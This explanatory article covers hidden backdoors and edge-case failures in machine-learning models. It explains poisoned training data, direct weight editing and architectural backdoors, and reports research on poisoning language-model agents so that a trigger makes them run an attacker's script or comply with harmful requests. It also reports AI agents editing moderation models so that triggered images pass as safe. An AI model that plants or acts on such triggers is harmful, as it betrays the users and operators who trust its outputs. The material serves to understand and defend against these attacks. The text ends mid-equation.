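# Hidden backdoors and edge-case failures in image and language models, and what it takes to fix them

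## Learned models, hidden triggers and levels of access

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden response that someone has deliberately put there. The model works normally until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it gives the output the attacker chose. Researchers have planted backdoors in face-recognition models and in language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model can also go wrong on a rare input without any attacker, because its training left a gap; this is called an edge-case failure. Backdoors and edge-case failures are both hard to notice in ordinary use, since a model with either may answer correctly almost all the time. They also differ from most software bugs, because the faulty behaviour is stored in numbers the model learned from examples rather than in code a programmer wrote. What someone can do about either fault depends largely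 on which parts of the system they can access.

### A door that opens for sunglasses

Suppose an office door has a camera instead of a badge reader. Staff enrol with a photograph, and the door then opens for them and stays shut for everyone else. Its one fault is that any stranger wearing a certain make of green sunglasses gets in, and the log records the entry under the name of an employee, Dana. Other sunglasses have no effect.

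*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a case close to this one. A face-recognition system identifies anyone wearing one particular pair of reading glasses as a person the attacker has chosen, while a different pair has no effect. The setting is also a company that replaces its badges with face recognition, where the attacker would sensibly choose an employee who is allowed into most rooms.

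The part of the door that tells faces apart is a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. It starts from the brightness of each pixel and ends in a score for each enrolled employee. The numbers by which it multiplies are the weights. Before training they are random and the scores mean nothing. The training program then feeds in a photograph together with the right name and computes the loss, a single number for how far the scores are from the right answer. It works out for every weight whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would make the loss smaller, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. If θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, each round is

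θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

where ∇L is the list of slopes, one per weight. After a very large number of rounds the maker stores the result in a file, the checkpoint, and copies it to the door.

This procedure sets the weights automatically, without checking why a photograph has a particular label. One way to plant a trigger is to include photographs of various people wearing the green sunglasses in the training set, all labelled "Dana". The loss then shrinks fastest if the sunglasses count heavily towards Dana's score.

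A toy version with three numbers shows where the rule ends up. Let the door compute

score for Dana = 5 × (likeness to Dana) + w × (green sunglasses) − 4

and open if the score is above zero. Dana has a likeness of 1 and scores 1, so the door opens. A stranger with a likeness of 0.1 scores −3.5 and stays outside. In an honest model w is 0 and the sunglasses change nothing. In the altered model w is 9, and the same stranger in the green sunglasses scores 5.5 and walks in. The program that does the sum is identical in the two cases. A real network has millions of weights, none of which carries a label such as "green sunglasses", and the rule is usually spread over many of them. A programmer who reads the door's code line by line will find instructions to fetch an image, load the weights, multiply and compare the result with a threshold. There is no line about sunglasses to find.

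(Many real doors work with embeddings instead of a score per employee. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a model turns a face, and the door opens if the list is close enough to one on file. The trigger then has to pull every wearer's embedding towards Dana's. The code is just as innocent.)

### Defining and measuring a backdoor

Write f for the honest model and f′ for the altered one. Let x be an ordinary input, t(x) the same input with the trigger added, and c the output that the attacker wants. A backdoor then satisfies two conditions:

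f′(x) = f(x) for almost every ordinary x

f′(t(x)) = c

In the door example, x is a photograph of the person standing there, t(x) is a photograph of the same person wearing green sunglasses, and c is "Dana". A model f without the backdoor would normally give f(t(x)) = f(x), since sunglasses don't change a person's identity.

The word "almost" allows for a visitor who happens to own the green sunglasses. If such visitors were common, someone would soon notice the fault. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary of the field published by the US standards agency NIST, therefore requires that a trigger be rare in the normal operating environment.

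The definition varies with the problem. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) compares the altered model's output with the correct answer instead of with an honestly trained model's output. It also allows a trigger made of several objects, such as a red hat worn with a blue bow tie, where neither works alone. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a subtler trigger. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it find a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that secures approval. Here t depends on the key and on the particular x, and the only general limit is that t(x) stays within a small distance γ of x. Using this trigger requires the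 key, whereas anyone who hears about a sunglasses trigger can use it.

Real models meet the two conditions only approximately, so researchers report two percentages. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen response, or Pr[f′(t(x)) = c]. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right, or Pr[f′(x) = y], where y is the correct answer. If 200 strangers try the door in green sunglasses and 190 get in as Dana, the attack success rate is 95%. Dana should not be among the 200, because the door would open for her anyway. If 1,000 people try the door without the sunglasses and it responds correctly to 985, clean accuracy is 98.5%.

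Both figures can be very high at once. Raj and colleagues planted 50 single-object triggers, one per network, using sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and false moustaches in various colours, and added ten networks with two-object triggers. On average the networks misclassified 99% of the images with the trigger and classified 98% of the clean ones correctly. They made their triggered images by pasting a picture of the accessory onto a photograph, which makes the attack easier than it would be in a dim lobby. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used objects that people actually wore or held, and found that position was critical because face models respond strongly to things near the middle of the face and much less to things at its edge. An attack success rate is therefore specific to how the trigger is worn and which camera captures it.

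Buyers usually check clean accuracy, but it is nearly useless as a test for backdoors. If one test photograph in 10,000 includes the green sunglasses, a door that fails on every such photograph loses a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. Equal accuracy also does not establish the first condition of the definition, because two models that are each right 98% of the time can disagree on as many as 4% of inputs.

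### Other faults that open the same door

Suppose the door also opens for a stranger whenever low winter sun lights their face from one side, because none of the training photographs had that lighting. This is an edge-case failure, which nobody planted and which may not be discovered until the first sunny winter day.

With an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the model alone and calculates an input that it will get wrong. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes how Sharif and colleagues computed a pattern for a spectacle frame that easily deceived face-recognition models. To an onlooker, this attack looks like the one with the green sunglasses, but the computed frame exploits weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind, while the sunglasses rely on a model that somebody altered beforehand. Prior alteration is a useful way to distinguish the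 two attacks because the usual definitions overlap. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misbehave, which would also cover t(x), and Goldwasser and colleagues likewise note that a backdoored input can count as an adversarial example.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in outside text that an application combines with its designer's trusted instruction to a language model. If the office has an assistant that reads visitors' emails and prints passes, an attacker might email it a command to print a master pass. This can work even if the model's weights contain no backdoor.

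An ordinary software backdoor is malicious code, such as a line that grants access to anyone who types a certain password. A programmer can find that line and delete it. In presenting its research on backdoors in language models, Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with the code that runs them. Malware scanners and standard software practices are the first defence for the code. A poisoned model, by contrast, has learned a conditional response that is stored in its weights.

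### Why source code and weights are different things to have

For conventional software, having the source code is close to having everything. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of open-source software, gives the Linux kernel as an example. People wrote the kernel's source code, developers can read and modify it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the running program from it. A learned model can't be rebuilt from the code that runs it. The code that runs the door's network would run many other networks equally well, and it contains no information from which to reconstruct the weights.

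In January 2026, the social network X published code for the system that selects posts for its users. According to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the release covered the architecture and the logic but left out the internal parameters of the model, Phoenix, and its training data. Lazzaroni, a researcher who simulates such platforms, told Engadget in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* that "we don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm". An earlier release, from when the company was still Twitter, had the same gap. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that outsiders could not run the models and so could not use the code to explain why a given tweet had reached a given user. Similarly, publishing all the code for the office door would not reveal the sunglasses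 trigger.

The opposite case is at least as common. When Meta released its language model LLaMa in February 2023, it gave out the weights and the code needed to run them, as Young (2026) recounts in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI*. Anyone who has both can run the model, test it and examine its internals without seeing the training data. If the model has a backdoor, it is encoded in the weights they have.

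The term "source code" is ambiguous for learned models. The G7 digital ministers adopted a common vocabulary in Paris on 29 May 2026, with help from the Open Source Initiative, and it lists weights, deployment code, training code and training data as separate elements. Training code produces the model, and deployment code runs it. An "Open Weights" model, as the G7 defines it, includes the weights and deployment code but need not include the training code or training data. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, because the data programs the model.

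Schneier's comparison holds in one important respect. The door's faulty rule existed in human-readable form only in the training set, as photographs of various people in green sunglasses labelled with the wrong name. The comparison holds less well for rebuilding. A compiler turns the same source into the same program, whereas the Open Source Initiative notes that even a system's creators struggle to replicate a training run reliably. A person can also alter the weights directly by training the model further on new examples, without the original data. So when someone says a model cannot be fixed without its source code, they may mean the deployment code, the training code or the training data, but not the weights.

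### Five levels of access

Someone with black-box access, such as a visitor in front of the camera, can only send inputs and see outputs. The next level is access to the surrounding source code, which at the door is the program that crops the photograph, applies the threshold, keeps the log and releases the latch. With white-box access, a person can read the weights in the checkpoint and follow the network's internal activity on any photograph. Write access is the ability to change the weights and install the changed model. Both are needed, because correcting a copy on an engineer's laptop does not change the model running at the door. The last level is access to the training data and pipeline, which include the photographs, their labels, and the code and settings that turned them into weights.

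Published schemes divide this range differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count both reading the weights and fine-tuning as white-box access, and put source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, group the training data with the weights. Grey-box is the least settled term. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind an answer, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for the logs, prompts and settings of the deployed system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also concede that access is fragmented in practice, and that an investigator may have the weights but not the training data. The five levels are therefore ordered for convenience, and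 having one does not guarantee having the ones before it.

Who has access to what depends mainly on how the model reaches its users. A hosted model runs on its maker's servers, and customers send it requests over a network. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. A sealed device, such as a complete door unit bought from a supplier, contains a model that its owner cannot access.

| Level of access | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Sealed device |
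|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box use | Any customer | Anyone who runs a copy | Anyone in front of the camera |
| Surrounding source code | The maker for its servers; each customer for its own application | Everyone for the published deployment code; each operator for its own application | The device maker |
| Readable weights | The maker | Everyone | The device maker, or the firm that supplied the model |
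| Writable weights | The maker; sometimes customers, indirectly, through a fine-tuning service | Everyone, for their own copy | The device maker, through an update |
| Training data and pipeline | The maker | Usually the maker alone | Whoever trained the model |

The first column describes the most powerful generative models. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that these run on commercial providers' own machines and answer only queries, though a provider may also return the probability of an output. Specialists who test the models for dangerous abilities before release are often restricted to this black-box access and have days, rather than weeks, for the work, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-box access as the minimum for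 an audit and predicts that stronger assurance will require access to the model's weights or internal activity, or the ability to modify it.

A host can allow some of this without releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. A fine-tuning service also gives partial access. The customer supplies examples and can use the altered model, but cannot see its weights.

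The sealed device is unusual because the company has the door model's weights inside its own office wall but cannot read them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define access by what an investigator can obtain, regardless of the investigator's position. By that definition, the owner of a fully sealed door has hardly more access than the stranger in sunglasses. The device maker may also lack full access, because if it bought the face-recognition model from another firm, it may have the weights but no record of the photographs used to train it.

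Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the consequences with an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and prompts but cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can check whether poisoned training examples caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to infer a cause from them, with less confidence than the firm or the provider. In the door example, the office manager might notice that the system keeps recording Dana's arrival on days when she is on holiday. The device maker, if it holds the weights, could examine how the network responds to the faces in those photographs. Only the firm that trained the model could search the training data for pictures labelled with the wrong name.

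## How a trigger is planted in a model

An attacker can plant a trigger by putting mislabelled photographs in the training data, changing the weights of a finished model, or building the trigger into the network's design before training. Each method requires a different kind of access and puts the fault in a different place.

### Poisoned training data

A door scorer with a single adjustable number shows why a few bad examples can be enough. Let

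score = 3a + wt − 1

where a is +1 for staff and −1 for strangers, and t is 1 if the person is wearing the green sunglasses and 0 otherwise. The door opens if the score is above zero. Without the sunglasses, staff score 2 and strangers score −4, whatever the value of w. A stranger in the sunglasses scores w − 4, so the door opens for all such strangers once w exceeds 4.

Suppose w starts at 0 and training adjusts only w. A common loss for yes-or-no decisions is

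L = ln(1 + e^(−y · score))

where y is +1 if the label says "open" and −1 if it says "keep shut". The slope of this loss with respect to w is

∂L/∂w = −y · t / (1 + e^(y · score))

The attacker adds photographs of strangers in green sunglasses and labels them "open". For these, y and t are both 1, and at w = 0 the slope is about −0.98. With a step size of 1, the first mislabelled example raises w to 0.98. Four more raise it to 1.94, 2.82, 3.59 and 4.19, and the door now opens for any stranger in green sunglasses.

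If the training program then works through a million clean photographs in which nobody wears the green sunglasses, w stays at 4.19. Every photograph has t = 0, so the slope for w is exactly 0. Training on these photographs doesn't correct the fault because the fault has no effect on their scores. An ordinary test misses it for the same reason, as the scores for w = 0 and w = 5 show.

| Person at the door | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 5 |
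|---|---|---|
| Staff, no green sunglasses | 2 (opens) | 2 (opens) |
| Stranger, no green sunglasses | −4 (shut) | −4 (shut) |
| Staff in green sunglasses | 2 (opens) | 7 (opens) |
| Stranger in green sunglasses | −4 (shut) | 1 (opens) |

The toy model holds the 3 and the −1 fixed. In real training, the bad photographs would distort those numbers too, but clean photographs would push them back because both numbers affect clean scores. The weights in a real network that respond to green lenses also respond to other things, so clean training changes them slightly, and a real backdoor may fade where the toy model's w would not. Only a correctly labeled photograph of a stranger in green sunglasses would lower w directly, so the attacker has another reason to choose a rare trigger.

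*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a general version of this argument. It considers ordinary data that varies in only some of the possible input directions. A model can learn to respond to a trigger that shifts the input in an unused direction without changing its scores on clean data. If training finds a model that fits all the examples, including the mislabelled ones, that model will very probably respond to the trigger on new inputs as the attacker intended. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how reliable the attack must be and how complex the model is, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share of the data can be extremely small.

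The proof assumes a training method that only has to fit the examples. Manoj and Blum also show that a stricter method, which requires a wide gap between the two classes, cannot fit the poisoned examples if the trigger's shift is no larger than that gap. This failure would reveal the contamination.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack on neural networks. It considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and then checks only its accuracy. In the first experiment, a network that read handwritten digits learned to misread any digit with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image. That corner is always dark in the ordinary images, so t = 0 throughout the clean data, as in the toy example. The network made the attacker's chosen mistake on at least 99.91% of the altered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage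 points.

Gu and colleagues poisoned a detector of American road signs so that it read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the detector misread 90% to 94% of the stop signs that carried it. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, against 90% for an unpoisoned detector. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector classified a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. They found groups of neurons, the small units that make up each layer of the network, that were active only when the sticker was present.

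They also tested whether the backdoor would survive when the network was retrained on clean images to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network got 74.9% of clean Swedish signs right but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, while a network derived from a backdoor-free model scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor had survived in a weakened form. The test was mild, however, because the retraining replaced only the last layers and left the trigger-sensitive neurons unchanged.

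### How much poison a language model needs

Gu and colleagues noted that their attack on the digit reader worked with only 10% of the training images poisoned. No attacker could supply 10% of the training text for a large language model, which may come from much of the public web. Even 0.1% would be a huge amount of text. If an attack always required the same share of the training data, larger models would be safer because they are trained on more text.

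Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

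Souly and colleagues tried to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it in a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They measured perplexity, which is high for improbable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, whereas 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text.

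This agrees with Manoj and Blum's theorem that what matters is the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. In the theorem, the number sufficient to plant a backdoor grows with the model's complexity, but Souly and colleagues saw no such growth over a twentyfold range of model sizes. The number of poisoned examples also largely decided the outcome when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

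The figure of 250 is specific to the experiment. Gibberish is about the simplest response an attacker could want, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Their largest model is small by current standards. They also stopped before post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, so they could not say whether the backdoor would reach the product that people use. In a separate experiment, they planted a trigger that switched a model's output from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, a decline the toy scorer leaves out, and the pace varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

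### Whether poison survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through the whole process. Their models were agents, which write text and issue commands to a computer. The planted response was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one memorised command allows any number of later attacks.

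The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and automatically checked practice on terminal tasks. They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's own request without further action by the attacker.

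| Size of model | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure suits an agent that will meet the trigger many times. But it is generous, since an independent 8% chance on each attempt would give a 32-attempt figure of 93%. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on standard tests matched those of clean models.

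Clean post-training made the backdoor more effective. The success rate was low right after the initial training on web text, because the model had not yet been trained on the conversation format it would later use. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the rate reached 92.0% after training on clean examples in that format, then was 91.3% and 92.7% after the two remaining stages.

Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact produced this result, whereas sample conversations showing the behaviour reached only 3.2% in the same setting. Hu and colleagues suggest that later clean conversations overwrite a learned style of reply but do not contradict a stated fact. If they are right, the stated fact is like w in the toy scorer, because no clean example affects it.

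The attack also needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish experiment, about half a million at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to every behaviour and trigger.

Later training sometimes disables a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned during fine-tuning to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt included the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Further training on unpoisoned comparisons between harmless and harmful answers then deactivated the backdoor, and the models responded alike with and without the phrase.

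The two results may differ because of what the clean data covered. Comparisons about harmful requests train the behaviour that this backdoor altered, even if the trigger phrase never appears, so they probably change weights the backdoor depends on. Clean terminal tasks had no such connection to a rule about one company's file paths. This explanation is not established, and in the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, other kinds of backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived clean safety training. The evidence does show that clean post-training cannot be relied on to remove whatever was in the web text.

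### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can write to the checkpoint doesn't need poisoned examples. In the toy scorer, they would open the file and replace the 0 for w with a 5. In a real network, the attacker has to find weights that can encode the new rule without disrupting the old ones.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a backdoor can be added to an already trained image classifier by editing its weights directly. Some neurons in these models can be disabled without any loss of accuracy. The researchers altered the weights around such neurons so that they responded strongly to a trigger and raised the score of the attacker's chosen class. They did not need the original training data and could make the edits on a single laptop. Across four image datasets, including one of faces, the attack success rate was at least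 96% and accuracy fell by no more than about four percentage points.

The spare room exists because training can lower the loss without making every neuron useful. Networks usually have more neurons than their task requires, and some end up contributing almost nothing on ordinary inputs. If a neuron's output is close to zero on all of those inputs, the weights that carry its output onward are multiplying something close to zero. Anyone can then change these weights a great deal without changing the model's ordinary answers, for the same reason that w could be 0 or 5 in the toy example.

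Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of abnormal inputs that a type of model could label in any way while still answering correctly on normal data. In their framework, a backdoor is possible only if this capacity is above zero, and they identify learning problems where it is zero. In modern networks, it is far above zero.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, used spare neurons to take over language-model agents. The authors work at Microsoft and call their method Lazarus. It concerns the last layer of neurons before the model chooses its next token. If h is the model's internal state at that point, the layer adds

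a₁(h) · d₁ + a₂(h) · d₂ + … + a_N(h) · d_N

to the state. Each activation a_n(h) is a single number for how strongly neuron n responds to h, and each d_n is a fixed list of weights that makes some tokens more likely and others less. Lazarus picks neurons that hardly matter on ordinary text. It changes their incoming weights so that the activation stays near zero until the trigger appears, and their outgoing weights so that d_n strongly favours one token. An agent's command is a sequence of tokens, and the method uses one neuron for each. Every neuron responds to the trigger together with the part of the command already written, so the neurons act in turn and spell the command out.

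Such neurons are plentiful. Zeng and colleagues silenced 128 of them, far more than the attack needs, in an 8-billion-weight model and in a 27-billion-weight model, and compared next-token probabilities before and after. The average difference, measured as KL divergence (κ), stayed below 0.001. A standard inequality limits the average shift in the probability of any outcome to √(κ/2), which here is about 2.2 percentage points.

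In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer. They set the new weights using 23 recorded working sessions, seven with the trigger and 16 without. The altered model then predicted the complete command in 98.8% of new sessions with the trigger and in none without it. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, editing six neurons using 23 sessions achieved only 51% on sessions with the trigger. Using about 2,400 sessions raised the rate to 99.7% for Nemotron and 83.7% for Qwen. The command in these tests only printed a short piece of text.

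Zeng and colleagues measured these rates by checking which tokens the model predicted on recorded sessions, and they say tests in which triggered agents act freely are still needed. Agent programs also differ in the command formats they expect. When one edit to Qwen3.6-27B had to work across several programs, its success rate was 75% and 26% on two formats from its training sessions and 40% on a format not in those sessions. Ordinary performance held up fairly well. The unedited Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks and each edited version completed 37, a difference that could be due to chance because each task was attempted only once.

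An AI agent, Claude Code, came up with the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) left the whole job to agents. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 access to vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text, and had them design a trigger and edit the weights to match, without any training. The trigger could change each pixel's brightness by at most four levels, too little for a person to see.

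Three of the target models decide whether an image breaks a platform's rules. After the edits, adding the trigger to images that a model would otherwise have rejected made 93% to 100% of them pass as safe. On clean images, the models' performance changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents altered between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights, for under $30 per model and in less than two and a half hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the six runs on these models.

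In two other models, which read text in images, the edits made the trigger produce the answer "1337" regardless of what the document said. The success rate ranged from 78% to 100%. It was lowest on photographs of receipts, where the trigger often failed to produce "1337" on tall, narrow images but still corrupted the answer on every receipt.

Here too, the agents repeatedly chose spare neurons, ones that were weak or inactive on clean images, and connected them into a path from the pixels to the answer. In ShieldGemma 2, one of the moderation models, Opus edited the final layer so that the trigger shifted the output towards "safe". Mythos instead altered the part that processes the image, so that it encoded any picture with the trigger as if it were a blank grey one, which the unmodified rest of the model correctly classified as harmless.

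Hong and colleagues needed a carefully designed procedure for each type of network. Five years later, an agent could work out a suitable edit for an unfamiliar model in an afternoon, although it still needed a copy of the weights and a way to deploy the altered version. Such edits leave traces, and both 2026 papers report that auditors who could read the weights found most or all of the altered models.

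### Building the trigger into the architecture

A network's architecture defines which layers it has, what each one computes and how they connect. Gu and colleagues pointed out that the simplest backdoor would be a second network, running beside the first, that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. They set the idea aside because they assumed the customer would specify the architecture, but many developers download the architecture along with the weights.

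Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023), built a backdoor of this kind into image classifiers. They added a connection that carries the raw image past the early layers to a detector for a small black-and-white checkerboard. The detector's output is close to zero for ordinary images, but when the checkerboard appears, it becomes large enough to overwhelm the signals the later layers rely on.

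The detector does fixed arithmetic on pixel values and has no learned weights. In terms of the toy scorer, someone has written

score = 3a + 9t − 1

into the program, with the 9 as a constant. A suspicious owner might discard every learned number, start again from random ones and train on honest photographs. Training would recover something like the 3 and the −1, and the 9 would still be there. Another weight could in theory learn to cancel the constant, but only from examples with t = 1, and honest data has none.

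An early version of the detector built by Bober-Irizar and colleagues looked for a white square, which also occurs in ordinary pictures. With some designs like this, the network learned during training to counteract the disturbance. A checkerboard is rarer and avoids this problem. The detector also has to work on the raw image, because retraining changes how the early layers transform a picture, so nobody can predict what a checkerboard will look like after passing through them.

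To compare the routes, the researchers took classifiers with a poisoned-data, handcrafted or architectural backdoor, erased their weights and retrained them on photographs of celebrities. The first two kinds of backdoor disappeared because they existed only in the weights. The architectural backdoor survived. On pictures with the checkerboard, the network identified everyone as Will Smith, and its accuracy fell to chance.

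The attacker did not choose Will Smith. Someone who designs the architecture cannot know how the later weights will process the disturbance, so the attacker can cause errors with this backdoor but can't control which ones. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a version that produces a chosen class every time, even after retraining, but it requires an odd-looking output layer that a reviewer could easily notice. At a door, the basic version would be more likely to lock people out or confuse them with one another than to admit a stranger as Dana.

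The same study tested ordinary fine-tuning, in which the owner keeps the old weights as a starting point. It took classifiers trained on German road signs and trained them further on clean Belgian ones. The poisoned-data backdoor faded slowly, the handcrafted one was gone after a single pass through the data, and the architectural one remained. Hong and colleagues had reported that handcrafted backdoors resist fine-tuning. The two papers used different networks and data, so the disagreement suggests that a handcrafted backdoor's durability depends on the particular edit and on the new training.

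Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, extended the method to current models that combine images and text. Their change to the architecture can be written as

φ′(x) = φ(x) + s · T(x)

where φ(x) is the model's internal state partway through its work, T(x) is 1 if the text input contains the trigger and 0 if not, and s is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the state towards something the attacker wants. This is the toy scorer's wt with a whole list of numbers in place of w. Unlike the checkerboard, it gives the attacker a say in the result. Briglia and colleagues used it to distort answers about images, promote a brand, reorder search results and make image generators produce harmful pictures. The attacker calculates s from one particular set of weights, however, so there is less reason to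 expect the same effect after someone retrains the model from scratch.

An architectural backdoor is in the code that defines the network, so a reviewer could find it without seeing the weights. With the other two routes, a programmer who reads the code finds nothing wrong. An architectural backdoor may still be hard to spot, because its extra operations use ordinary components and a modern model has a great many of them. Briglia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such changes were difficult to detect even in simpler networks.

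### Evidence of use outside research

All of the attacks above were experiments. The closest thing to a public case that Zeng and colleagues cite is a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security. Its researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model, to state a chosen falsehood, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The altered model performed normally on standard tests. This showed that a tampered model could be shared publicly without appearing faulty, although the edit changed only one fact and was meant as a warning.

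Evidence also suggests that attackers can get the access they need. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of a typical collection of training text, more than the 0.1% in the experiment with agents. Briglia and colleagues note that attackers recently compromised LiteLLM, a widely used software package for AI applications. That attack involved conventional software, but altered model files could reach users through similar channels.

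None of this is a documented case of a criminal or a government using a planted trigger against real users, but that absence is only weak evidence that it has never happened. A backdoor has a visible effect only when someone uses it. The victim would then see a single wrong decision that looks much like an ordinary mistake, such as a door opening for someone logged under another person's name.

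## Failures on particular inputs that nobody planted

A model that nobody has tampered with can also fail every time on a particular input. The cause may be a word that rarely appeared in its training data, a shortcut it learned from that data, many tiny changes to the input that add up, or an input unlike anything it was trained on. Some of these faults behave so much like backdoors that it is hard to say how the two differ.

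### Tokens that hardly appear in training

In early 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT could not repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp". *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that it answered "distribute" when asked to repeat that string, and "182" when asked to repeat "TheNitromeFan". An older OpenAI model answered similar requests with evasions and insults.

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it, and the model has a table with one embedding for each token. Developers set the list of tokens before they train the model, usually from a separate, smaller sample of text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. Even an odd string can therefore get its own token if it is frequent in the sample.

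SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit username. Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced it and several of the other strings to a forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. As outsiders, the readers could only theorize that these names were common enough in the tokenizer's sample to become tokens, and that someone then filtered the near-empty comments out of the training text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) could check the origin of such tokens directly for StarCoder2, a code-writing model whose tokenizer data is public. Several tokens that rarely appeared in the model's later training came from a single document, which repeats a very long name to show how long Java variable names can be.

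Let e be the embedding of such a token. The loss depends on e only when the token is in the input, so on every other example the slope for e is zero. The same thing protected w in the toy door scorer when nobody in the photographs wore green sunglasses. The embedding stays at the random value it started with, unless the training program also applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In that case

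e(after n steps) = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ · e(start)

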